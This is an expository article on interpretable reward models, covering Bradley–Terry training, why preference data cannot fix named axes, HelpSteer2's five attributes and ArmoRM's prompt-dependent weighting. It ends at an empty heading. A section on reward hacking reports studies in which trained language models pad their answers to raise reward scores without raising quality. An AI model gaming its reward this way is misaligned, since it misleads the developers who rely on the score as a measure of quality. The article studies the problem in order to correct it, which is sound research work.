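# Interpretable reward models whose dimensions correspond to named attributes

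## What a reward model computes and what it means to name one of its dimensions

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use reward models to train large language models. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Most reward models return only the reward. In an interpretable reward model, parts of the computation correspond to attributes that people can name and judge, such as correctness, safety or verbosity, so a reader can see what raised or lowered a score.

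The training procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. RLHF matters most for qualities that no program can check, and Lambert ranks style and tone high among them.

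Each preference label marks which of two answers is better. In an example from *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a student asks how to reply to a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer advises a polite apology with a reason and supplies a short draft. The other tells the student to say they were busy and adds that professors have to deal with it. The label marks the polite answer as better. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to politeness and professionalism, which is surely right, but the polite answer is also longer and includes a draft the student can copy. The label alone doesn't show which of these differences explains the preference.

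### From hidden state to reward

A reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer. The network turns the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ into a hidden state $h(x,y)$, a vector of typically a few thousand numbers, which the standard design takes from the last token (the last word or piece of a word) of the answer. An ordinary language model would use this vector to predict the next token. A reward model instead passes it through a linear head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

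$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n$$

The weight vector $w$ is the same for every prompt and answer, so the reward depends only on the hidden state's component along $w$. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, therefore treats $w$ as the natural axis for every question about what such a model rewards. The individual coordinates $h_1, h_2, \dots$ are less helpful because training doesn't assign a meaning to any of them, so a list of the largest weights does not by itself explain what the model rewards.

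To fit the weights, developers need a rule that connects rewards to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula by modeling a judge who perceives each answer's reward plus random noise and picks the answer with the larger total. The formula follows exactly if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution. A reward gap of 1 in favor of $A$ gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, a 73% chance that the judge prefers $A$. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

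The training loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and about 1.31 when it is 1 lower. Training lowers the average loss over the dataset by widening the gaps that agree with the labels. Because the loss depends only on the gap between two answers to the same prompt, it doesn't change if we add a constant to every reward, or even an amount that varies from prompt to prompt. Zeng and colleagues note that the data therefore do not determine a single best reward function unless someone fixes the reward of a reference answer.

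### Reward hacking and verbosity

Reward hacking means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality that the score should measure. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting because the language model does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but higher reward no longer reliably means higher quality. In an experiment that Lambert recounts, Bai and colleagues (2022) split a preference dataset in half and fitted one reward model to each half. They then trained a language model against one reward model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second.

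The most common form of reward hacking, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), exploits writing style, especially length. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a widely used reward model from the Skywork series and tested the trained model on two sets of chat prompts. On AlpacaEval, the average answer grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9, a clear case of reward hacking. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the average answer also grew, from 1,139 to 2,374 tokens, but the score rose from 66.6 to 85.8.

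The extra length apparently did not produce that second gain. Li and colleagues repeated the training with each reward multiplied by a factor that shrinks as an answer grows longer relative to others for the same prompt. The model then scored 85.9 on Arena-Hard-Auto with 1,377 tokens, and 44.1 on AlpacaEval with 859. Most of the padding had been useless, but it did not always lower scores. Without the penalty, the larger Qwen3-8B improved slightly on AlpacaEval even as its answers doubled in length.

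Reward models do not all favor long answers, so one correction for length will not work for all of them. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared how often five reward models ranked a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, depending on whether the correct solution was concise or verbose. An older model built on DeBERTa did so 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. For a reward model from AllenAI, the figures were 81.2% and 56.2%, so verbosity counted against the correct solution. The bias has to be found separately in each model, and a single score does not show which attributes to check.

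One way to make a reward model more interpretable is to have it write out its reasons. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey, lists interpretability among the weak points of scalar rewards and describes generative reward models, which produce a written critique, as more expressive. But a critique can be wrong even when the verdict is right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' critiques with human ones on the same pairs. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with a flawed critique. A model can often guess the right verdict because there are only two options. These flawed critiques are a reason to look for attributes in the computation of the score itself.

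### History: taking rewards apart before language models

Splitting a reward into meaningful parts predates RLHF for chatbots. In 2017 van Seijen and colleagues divided the reward of a reinforcement learning agent into components, $R = \sum_c R_c$, and learned a separate estimate of future reward for each. According to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), they did this to speed up learning, because each component depends on fewer features of the situation. In 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues used the same split to explain an agent's choices. Their method, described in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), shows what the agent expects to gain and lose on each component by choosing one action over another. In this work a designer had written every component by hand, so a component called "speed" measured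 speed by definition.

A reward that a network learns from preferences offers no such guarantee. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) proposed simplifying a learned reward before inspecting it. They used a known result from reinforcement learning. If $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state of the environment, adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on future reward, never changes which behaviour is best. They searched over functions $\Phi$ for the equivalent reward that was closest to zero in most places, or that varied most smoothly over time.

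On a ten-by-ten grid, the search worked well for rewards that Jenner and Gleave had written and then deliberately obscured, recovering the single goal square. Rewards learned from synthetic preferences stayed noisy even after simplification. Jenner and Gleave thought the remaining noise probably showed errors in the learned reward accurately, which is useful to know but does not provide a list of attributes.

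### Three things called a named dimension

Work on language models uses the phrase "named dimension", or something close to it, for three different objects.

One kind of named dimension is an output trained on ratings. People score answers individually on fixed scales, as they did for the five attributes in the HelpSteer2 dataset, and developers train one output of the model to predict each scale. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes earlier multi-dimensional reward models as breaking the reward into attribute scores under the supervision of labelled data. Each output is named after its rating scale, and the name fits to the extent that the output predicts the ratings. Training an output this way doesn't ensure that the final reward uses it, so a model can report a verbosity score and compute its overall reward without it.

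A reward model with bottleneck values first computes a short list of these values, one per attribute, and then computes the reward from them alone: $r = g(c_1, \dots, c_K)$. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) builds a reward model this way, with concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. The values determine the reward, but this does not guarantee that the value labelled "helpfulness" reflects only helpfulness.

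The last use of the phrase covers directions and features that somebody describes after training. A concept vector is a direction in the hidden state, which researchers find by averaging the difference between the hidden states of texts that have an attribute and those of texts that lack it. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state as a few active features out of many thousands, and a person or another model then reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label for it. The label may be a good hypothesis about something the network already contained, but training did nothing to make it true.

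### Why preference labels do not fix the axes

A preference label doesn't show which attribute decided the comparison. Wang and colleagues note this as an obstacle to training a model on preferences alone and having it sort attributes such as correctness and tone into separate internal dimensions. They write the ideal reward as a weighted sum $w \cdot z$, in which each entry of $z$ measures one attribute and each weight gives that attribute's importance in the comparison at hand.

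A small example shows how far the trouble goes. Suppose a reward model has two internal dimensions, correctness and concision, each with weight 1. Answer $A$ beats answer $B$ by 2 on correctness and loses by 1 on concision. The attribute differences are $(2, -1)$, the weights are $(1, 1)$, and the reward gap is

$$1 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) = 1,$$

which the Bradley–Terry model turns into a 73% chance that people prefer $A$. Now replace the axes. Let the new first axis be correctness plus concision, keep concision as the second, and change the weights to $(1, 0)$. The differences become $(1, -1)$, and the gap is

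$$1 \times 1 + 0 \times (-1) = 1.$$

The two versions agree on every pair of answers because correctness plus concision, with a weight of 1, is the same sum as before. Every reward is unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the training loss are too, and no amount of preference data could favour one version over the other. But someone who still read the first axis as correctness would conclude that $A$ leads by 1 on correctness when it leads by 2. Worse, the weight of 0 on concision would suggest that the model ignores length, when it penalises long-windedness exactly as before.

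More generally, for any invertible matrix $M$, replacing $z$ by $Mz$ and $w$ by $(M^{-1})^{\top}w$ leaves $w \cdot z$ unchanged. Requiring the weights to be non-negative does not determine the axes uniquely, since both versions in the example have non-negative weights.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies judges who can prefer one of two options, call them equivalent, or call them incomparable because each is better in a different respect. If utilities are linear in known features, as the paper assumes, enough varied comparisons determine the sum of the objectives but "cannot identify individual objectives". With two objectives, the data don't determine which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the axes fit the data equally well. Ordinary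 preference pairs contain less information than these comparisons, so the ambiguity in a standard reward model can only be greater.

The names have to come from something other than preferences, most directly from labels on the attributes themselves. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses a similar problem in a reward model that estimates both a mean and a spread for each answer. Preference pairs alone cannot determine both values, but judgements of single answers against two fixed thresholds can.

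Another way to choose the axes is to constrain them. A sparsity constraint allows only a few features to be active for any one answer, which tends to count against axes that mix several attributes. An orthogonality constraint keeps the axes at right angles, but they remain at right angles when rotated together, so it needs a further rule, such as ranking directions by how much the data vary along them. Statisticians met the same difficulty in multidimensional scaling, which places items in a space so that the distances between them match people's judgments of how different the items are. Any rotation preserves those distances. *Bayesian Mixed Multidimensional Scaling for Auditory Processing* (2022) explains that giving each person their own weights on a shared set of axes removes the freedom to rotate and leaves only the order and signs of the axes open. Axes that come from a constraint still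 have no names, so somebody must look at what each direction responds to and propose one.

### Two questions for every case

Two questions apply to each reward model and method below: does each named dimension respond to its attribute and little else, and does the final reward depend only on the named dimensions?

To test whether a dimension measures the attribute it is named after, one can change that attribute in an answer, hold the others fixed, and check which dimensions change. Good agreement with human ratings is weaker evidence, because the ratings may mix attributes. If raters tend to give detailed answers high marks for correctness, a dimension can predict their correctness ratings well by measuring detail. A single pair of answers with identical values on every named dimension but different rewards is enough to show that something unnamed also contributes to the reward.

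A model's attribute scores can be accurate but explain little about its overall reward if that reward is computed separately. A bottleneck makes the reward depend on the named values by construction, but those values may then measure more than their names suggest. Preference training favours any information that helps predict the labels. If length helps but has no named value of its own, it can affect the reward only through values with other names, so the value called "helpfulness" may come to partly measure length. Researchers call this concept leakage, and a model with this problem can still look fully interpretable.

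## HelpSteer2: scores learned from human ratings of five attributes

The most direct way to make a dimension correspond to a named attribute is to train it on human ratings of that attribute. A team at NVIDIA collected such ratings in two datasets, HelpSteer in 2023 and HelpSteer2 in 2024. Both cover five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Later datasets in the series contain other kinds of feedback instead.

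### How people rated the answers

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 10,681 prompts with two answers each. Most of the prompts come from conversations that ChatGPT users shared online, and most of the answers come from NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored the answers from 0 to 4 on each attribute.

Under the written rubric, an answer gets 4 for correctness if it is completely accurate and omits nothing necessary, 2 if it mixes correct and incorrect information, and 0 if everything in it is wrong. Complexity ranges from language a child could follow to language only an expert would write. The verbosity score depends on what the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. A high score for complexity or verbosity is neither good nor bad in itself.

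In one example from the guidelines, the prompt gives a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. Two answers get these ratings:

| Attribute | "No" | "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | 0 | 2 |

Both answers are right, but the longer one is slightly less helpful, presumably because the prompt asked for a yes or a no.

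At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated it, and Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the initial collection, kappa was 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence. After they filtered out about half of all ratings, it was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for both coherence and complexity.

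Coherence is hard to learn from these ratings, partly because nearly every answer is coherent (the average is 3.64 out of 4). The problem with complexity is that its score depends more on the question than on the answer, since a technical question tends to get technical answers from any model. *Poolwise* (2026), which studies how reward models compare answers across prompts, finds that 64% of the variation in HelpSteer2's complexity ratings lies between prompts, compared with 2% for helpfulness.

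### From five scores to one reward

The reward model's linear head has five outputs instead of one. The output for attribute $k$ is $\hat a_k = w_k \cdot h(x,y)$, and training minimises the squared error between these outputs and the human scores $a_k$, averaged over all answers:

$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} (\hat a_k - a_k)^2$$

Unlike preference pairs, ratings tie each output to its own attribute's scale, so mixing two attributes in one output would normally raise the loss. Ratings also fix the zero point, so a helpfulness score of 3 means "mostly helpful" whatever the prompt. A Bradley–Terry reward has no such fixed meaning. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained a Bradley–Terry model whose rewards on one benchmark ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

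A fixed weighted sum turns the five scores into one reward. For the model built on Llama 3 70B, it is

$$r = 0.65\,a_{\text{help}} + 0.8\,a_{\text{correct}} + 0.45\,a_{\text{coherent}} + 0.55\,a_{\text{complex}} - 0.4\,a_{\text{verbose}}$$

With the human ratings from the example, "No" scores 7.6 and the full sentence scores 6.7. Relative to the full sentence, "No" gains 0.65 from helpfulness and 0.8 from brevity, and loses 0.55 because its language is simpler.

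The negative sign means that if two answers have the same other four scores, the more verbose one gets the lower reward. Raters did not necessarily dislike long answers, since verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 (0.06). Wang and colleagues searched for weights that worked well on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer. They report 88.8% accuracy on the same benchmark, so that figure may be slightly too high. When they used the reward model to train language models, they kept only the first three terms, which removed the verbosity penalty.

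Either way, the reward depends only on the named scores, and a developer can change the penalty for verbosity without retraining the reward model. The same weights apply to every prompt, whereas ArmoRM, another model from 2024, adjusts its weights to the prompt.

### Helpfulness and correctness as near-duplicates

It is less clear that each score measures only its own attribute. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 raters score 37,120 answers on the same five attributes. The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets.

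| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer, correctness alone explains 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness (the square of their correlation). Adding the other three attributes raises this only to 73.0%, though Wang and colleagues present the four together as a fairly comprehensive account of what makes an answer helpful. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains 89%.

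Helpfulness and correctness ratings have a correlation of 0.943 in the data, so the model's scores for the two are hard to interpret separately. A correctness output that just rescaled the helpfulness rating would have a typical error of about 0.42 points on the 0–4 scale, compared with 1.27 for a model that always gave the average. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that the output has learned correctness in particular. The best test cases are answers that are correct but unhelpful, or helpful but incorrect, and the data contains few of them.

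The weights are hard to interpret for the same reason. Helpfulness and correctness have a combined weight of 1.45 in the 70B model, but a quite different split of that total could still rank most answers in the same order. For a larger 340B model, Wang and colleagues chose 0.74 for correctness and apparently 0.3 for helpfulness (the paper has a misprint here). The lower weight doesn't show that helpfulness is half as important in the larger model.

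*HelpSteer2-Preference* tests how much the extra attributes contribute. A model trained on helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and one trained on all five attributes scored 92.4. Wang and colleagues note that the five-attribute model gives more insight into an answer, but that the single score avoids conflicts between objectives and needs no weights to combine attributes.

### Do the qualities go together, or only the ratings?

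Helpfulness and correctness may be highly correlated because a wrong answer seldom helps anyone. The rubric also creates some overlap, because it treats helpfulness as an overall quality rating and lowers the correctness score when an answer leaves the task unfinished. Wang and colleagues suggest that correctness became a stronger predictor of helpfulness in HelpSteer2 because more capable models wrote almost all of their answers coherently, so differences in helpfulness depended mainly on factual accuracy.

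The other explanation is that raters form an overall impression and let it influence every score. Psychologists call this the halo effect, a term that *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Thorndike in 1920. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) describes a version that matters for rating language models, in which people mistake fluent text for truthful text.

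HelpSteer2's own figures contain a hint. Each score is the rounded mean of three ratings. If we treat the kappa of 0.79 as the correlation between two raters, the standard Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a three-person mean:

$$\frac{3 \times 0.79}{1 + 2 \times 0.79} \approx 0.92$$

If helpfulness and correctness were exactly the same quality, and each rater's errors on the two scores were independent, the two mean scores would have a correlation of about 0.92. The measured correlation is 0.943, so the raters probably made related errors on the two scores. The margin is small and the calculation is rough, but *Poolwise* reports lower single-rater reliabilities (0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness), which would widen the margin. A halo effect would produce related errors, and so would a rater who overlooks a factual mistake and reasonably marks the answer as both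 correct and helpful.

A more informative test would correlate one rater's helpfulness scores with another rater's correctness scores for the same answers, correcting for ordinary disagreement between raters. If this correlation is well below the correlation between the two scores from a single rater, part of the single-rater correlation comes from the rater and not from the answers. HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per answer, so its individual ratings could be used for this test. The test would not detect a halo effect that all raters share, such as a common tendency to trust fluent writing.

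To detect a shared halo, researchers need to change one quality of an answer and hold its factual content fixed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) describes a similar experiment, with answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Assertiveness distorted people's judgements of which answers contained errors, as the halo explanation predicts. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports a related correlation. Participants perceived longer answers as more factual, while a text measure of informational density had almost no relation to perceived factuality. This evidence is weaker because the study had no intervention, and longer answers may contain more facts.

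Both explanations are probably partly right. The difference between them matters most to someone reading a reward model's scores when an answer is fluent, confident and wrong, because a halo effect would raise its correctness score when that score should fall.

### UltraFeedback: ratings from GPT-4

Replacing the human raters with a model does not remove the problem. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to rate 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for each score. It scored all four answers to a prompt together to keep the standard consistent.

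Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgements with those of three people on 400 pairs of answers. GPT-4 agreed with an individual person 59.7% of the time, where chance is 33% because ties count as a third option. The three people agreed with each other 54.7% to 58.1% of the time, so GPT-4 agreed with them about as often as another person would have. But the comparison tested overall preference, so it does not show whether the honesty score measures honesty.

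When a language model scores several attributes in a single output, the earlier scores are in its context and pull the later ones towards them. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored summaries this way, and its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. UltraFeedback divides the judgement into four assessments with separate instructions, which may weaken this effect, but an overall impression of the answer could still influence all four.

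### From fixed ratings to written criteria

NVIDIA gradually moved away from the five scores. The best model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* started from the helpfulness-only model, continued training on preference pairs and reached 94.1 on RewardBench with a single output. (SMORM, a later model, keeps the attribute scores and trains them together with an overall preference score.) The next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), has one overall preference for each of 40,476 pairs, with a sentence or two from each rater explaining the choice.

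Attribute names can also come from raters' written feedback. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, used a language model to turn raters' comments into principles with a yes-or-no answer, such as "accuracy of information: yes". They chose yes or no because people differ on what separates a 3 from a 4. They kept a principle only if the other raters of the same answer had made a similar point, which left 1,414 distinct principles. The reward model takes a principle as part of its input, and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus the log-probability of "No". Users can therefore score answers on attributes that nobody planned for when the model was built.

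Wang and colleagues tested this on 487 pairs in which only one answer satisfied a given principle. Their model chose correctly 91.6% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that wasn't given the principle scored 89.5%, and did slightly better than their model on the pairs about accuracy. In most of these pairs, then, the answer that satisfies the principle is also the better answer overall, so a model can do well without isolating the attribute. The principle helped more on the pairs about repetition, where their model scored 100% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 89.7%.

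Results on another benchmark, RM-Bench, point the same way. The model preferred the right answer in 92.2% of the safety comparisons when the principle was always "accuracy of information", and in 96.9% when the principle matched the task. The accuracy score therefore responds to more than accuracy, unless the safer answers were also more accurate.

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, go further and have a language model write new criteria for each prompt before scoring the answers. They prove that for any finite list of criteria there is some true reward that has no correlation with any weighted sum of them. This limits fixed lists only in principle, because the proof constructs a reward to have this property, and human preferences need not resemble it. The practical argument against fixed lists is that criteria for checking a historical fact are of little use for judging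 a short story.

Written criteria, often called rubrics, also name the attributes being scored, and they cover far more attributes than five outputs can. But they lack a common scale. With HelpSteer2's outputs, a developer can track average verbosity throughout training, compare correctness across thousands of prompts and see the weight on each score, none of which is possible if every prompt has its own criteria. With rubrics, the attribute's name also becomes part of the instructions to a language model, and how the model turns those instructions into a score is no easier to inspect than an ordinary reward. If the model reasons in writing before each verdict, scoring takes over 100 times as long.

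A fixed set of rubrics can restore the common scale. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines three dimensions for Chinese legal answers: Style, Element (whether the answer covers the relevant parties, facts, statutes and decision) and Chain (whether the reasoning is complete and in order). A program scores Style by comparing features such as vocabulary and sentence length with those of real court judgments. A language model scores Element, and also Chain when the task does not prescribe the reasoning steps. Cai and colleagues then turned the scores into preference pairs and trained a separate Bradley–Terry model for each dimension. The labels give each dimension a definite but sometimes narrow meaning. Style, for example, means resemblance to existing judgments, whether or not those are well written.

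To avoid running three models, they also merged them. All three had started from the same weights $\theta_0$, so the merged model adds up the changes that each round of training had made:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + (\theta_{\text{style}} - \theta_0) + (\theta_{\text{element}} - \theta_0) + (\theta_{\text{chain}} - \theta_0)$$

The three weight changes were almost orthogonal, which gave some hope that they would not interfere. On Element, the merged model nearly matched the specialist, at 65.8 against 66.3. On Style, which tests picking genuine legal text over generated text, accuracy fell from 81.8% to 69.8%. On Chain, the specialist's choices among five candidate answers scored 50.5 and the merged model's scored 46.8, compared with 45.4 for the average candidate. Merging therefore lost more than two thirds of the specialist's advantage on legal reasoning.

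## ArmoRM: nineteen named scores weighted according to the prompt

NVIDIA's reward models weight their five scores the same way on every prompt. But safety should decide most comparisons between replies to a request for bomb-making instructions, and almost none between replies to an algebra question. ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model), which researchers in Illinois and Wisconsin released in 2024, has a gating network that reads the prompt and sets the weights of nineteen named scores. To motivate the design, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, imagine a reward model that shows that 60% of a high score came from length and 40% from helpfulness, so that a developer could see the bias and remove it.

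### Fitting the scores to a frozen reward model

ArmoRM starts from an existing reward model, a version of Llama-3 8B trained on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Wang and colleagues removed its head, froze the remaining weights, and fitted a new linear layer to absolute ratings from eight datasets. The layer has nineteen outputs, $r_k = w_k \cdot h(x,y)$, where $h(x,y)$ is the frozen model's hidden state.

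| Dataset | Examples | Scores fitted to it |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| BeaverTails | 30,000 | safety |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
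| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge's score |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following) |

The datasets use different scales, so Wang and colleagues rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1. BeaverTails labels answers only as safe or unsafe, and these labels became 1 and 0.

No answer has all nineteen ratings. A HelpSteer answer has five, and the loss simply leaves out the other fourteen:

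$$L = \sum_{(j,k)\ \text{rated}} \left(w_k \cdot h_j - a_{jk}\right)^2$$

Here $a_{jk}$ is the rating of answer $j$ on attribute $k$. Because the hidden states are frozen, the outputs share no trainable weights, so the problem splits into nineteen separate linear regressions that an ordinary CPU can solve.

This takes few resources, but each score is trained only on the answers in its own data. The code-readability score has been compared only with ratings of code, yet ArmoRM computes it for every answer, including poems and medical explanations, and we don't know what it measures in those.

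### The verbosity correction

Wang and colleagues found that most of the scores were highly correlated with HelpSteer's verbosity score. Any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights would therefore tend to favour verbose answers. To prevent this, they subtract a multiple of the verbosity score $r_v$ from each of the others:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k r_v$$

They choose $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score $r'_k$ has zero correlation with $r_v$ on a reference dataset. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, the right value follows in one line. The correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and

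$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_k - \lambda_k r_v,\ r_v) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_v) - \lambda_k \mathrm{Var}(r_v) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, r_v)}{\mathrm{Var}(r_v)}.$$

This is the slope of the line that best predicts $r_k$ from $r_v$. If predicted helpfulness rises by 0.5 on average when verbosity rises by 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5.

ArmoRM actually uses Spearman correlation, which compares the answers' rankings under the two scores, with UltraFeedback as the reference dataset. The formula above does not apply here, because changing $\lambda_k$ changes the ranking. But raising $\lambda_k$ never raises the Spearman correlation, so a simple search can find a value that brings it close to zero.

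A corrected score is no longer a predicted rating. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.30 and a verbosity score of 0.90 gets a corrected helpfulness of −0.15, which is outside the rating scale. In the Pearson version, the corrected score measures (up to a constant) how much more helpful an answer is than a typical answer of the same verbosity. That is reasonable to measure, but raters never scored it. The correction also removes any legitimate link between helpfulness and verbosity, such as when a question needs a long answer.

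Nor does zero correlation on UltraFeedback guarantee zero correlation elsewhere. Suppose that predicted helpfulness rises with verbosity at a slope of $b$ on some new set of answers. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r'_k, r_v) = (b - \lambda_k)\,\mathrm{Var}(r_v),$$

which is zero only if $b$ happens to equal $\lambda_k$. If $\lambda_k$ is 0.5 and the new slope is 0.2, the corrected score falls by 0.3 for each extra point of verbosity, and the model now has a bias against verbose answers. Reinforcement learning makes such a shift likely, because it moves the language model towards whatever answers score highest, and those may look quite unlike the answers in UltraFeedback. Even on the reference data, a corrected score could rise with verbosity among short answers, fall among long ones and still have a correlation of zero overall.

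### The gating network

The gating network reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the reward model has to compute anyway. It has three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and produces one number $u_k$ per score. A softmax turns these into weights that are non-negative and sum to one, and the reward is the weighted sum of the corrected scores:

$$g_k(x) = \frac{e^{u_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{u_j(x)}}, \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y)$$

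Wang and colleagues trained the gating network on preference pairs from ten datasets, with the hidden states and the nineteen scores frozen. They used the Bradley–Terry loss with a scaling factor $\beta$, so the probability of preferring answer $A$ to answer $B$ is $\sigma(\beta(R_A - R_B))$. Because the scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, a reward gap of 0.02 would give a probability of only 50.5% without scaling. With $\beta = 100$, the starting value, the same gap gives 88%. Training adjusts $\beta$ along with the network and takes less than ten minutes on one GPU.

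The gating network takes only the prompt as input, so it assigns the same weights to every answer to a given prompt. For a fixed prompt, the reward therefore depends only on the named scores.

The non-negative weights limit what the model can express. If a prompt asks for an explanation that a child could follow, the gating network can give the complexity score a weight near zero, but it can't make the weight negative. If two answers differ only in their complexity scores, the one with the higher complexity score therefore never gets the lower reward.

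Because its weights change with the prompt, ArmoRM also has no single reward direction $w$, unlike an ordinary reward model. For analyses that require one, the *reward-lens* library uses the average of the nineteen directions.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the sum includes only helpfulness and safety. The gating network gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the verbosity corrections are $\lambda = 0.5$ for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety.

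| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Safety | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| **Reward without correction** | **0.780** | **0.725** |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Corrected safety | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| **Reward with correction** | **0.366** | **0.495** |

Answer A wins before the correction and loses after it. Someone who looked only at the gating weights would struggle to see why. Helpfulness has 90% of the weight, and A has the higher predicted helpfulness. The explanation becomes clear if we multiply out the formula and collect the verbosity terms:

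$$R = 0.9\,r_{\text{help}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{safe}} - (0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.1)\,r_v = 0.9\,r_{\text{help}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{safe}} - 0.46\,r_v$$

A gains 0.09 over B from helpfulness, loses 0.035 from safety, and loses 0.184 from verbosity. Verbosity decides the comparison, although the gating network gave it no weight of its own. Explaining a reward therefore requires these final coefficients and the differences between the two answers' scores, not just the gating weights.

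Suppose a riskier prompt shifts the weights to 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety. B then wins by 0.810 to 0.478. The verbosity coefficient also changes, from −0.46 to −0.18, because the safety score has a smaller correction. The length penalty shrinks as a side effect of the weights on other attributes, though nothing about the riskier prompt makes padding matter less. A developer who wanted a constant penalty would have to set it separately.

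### Accuracy on RewardBench

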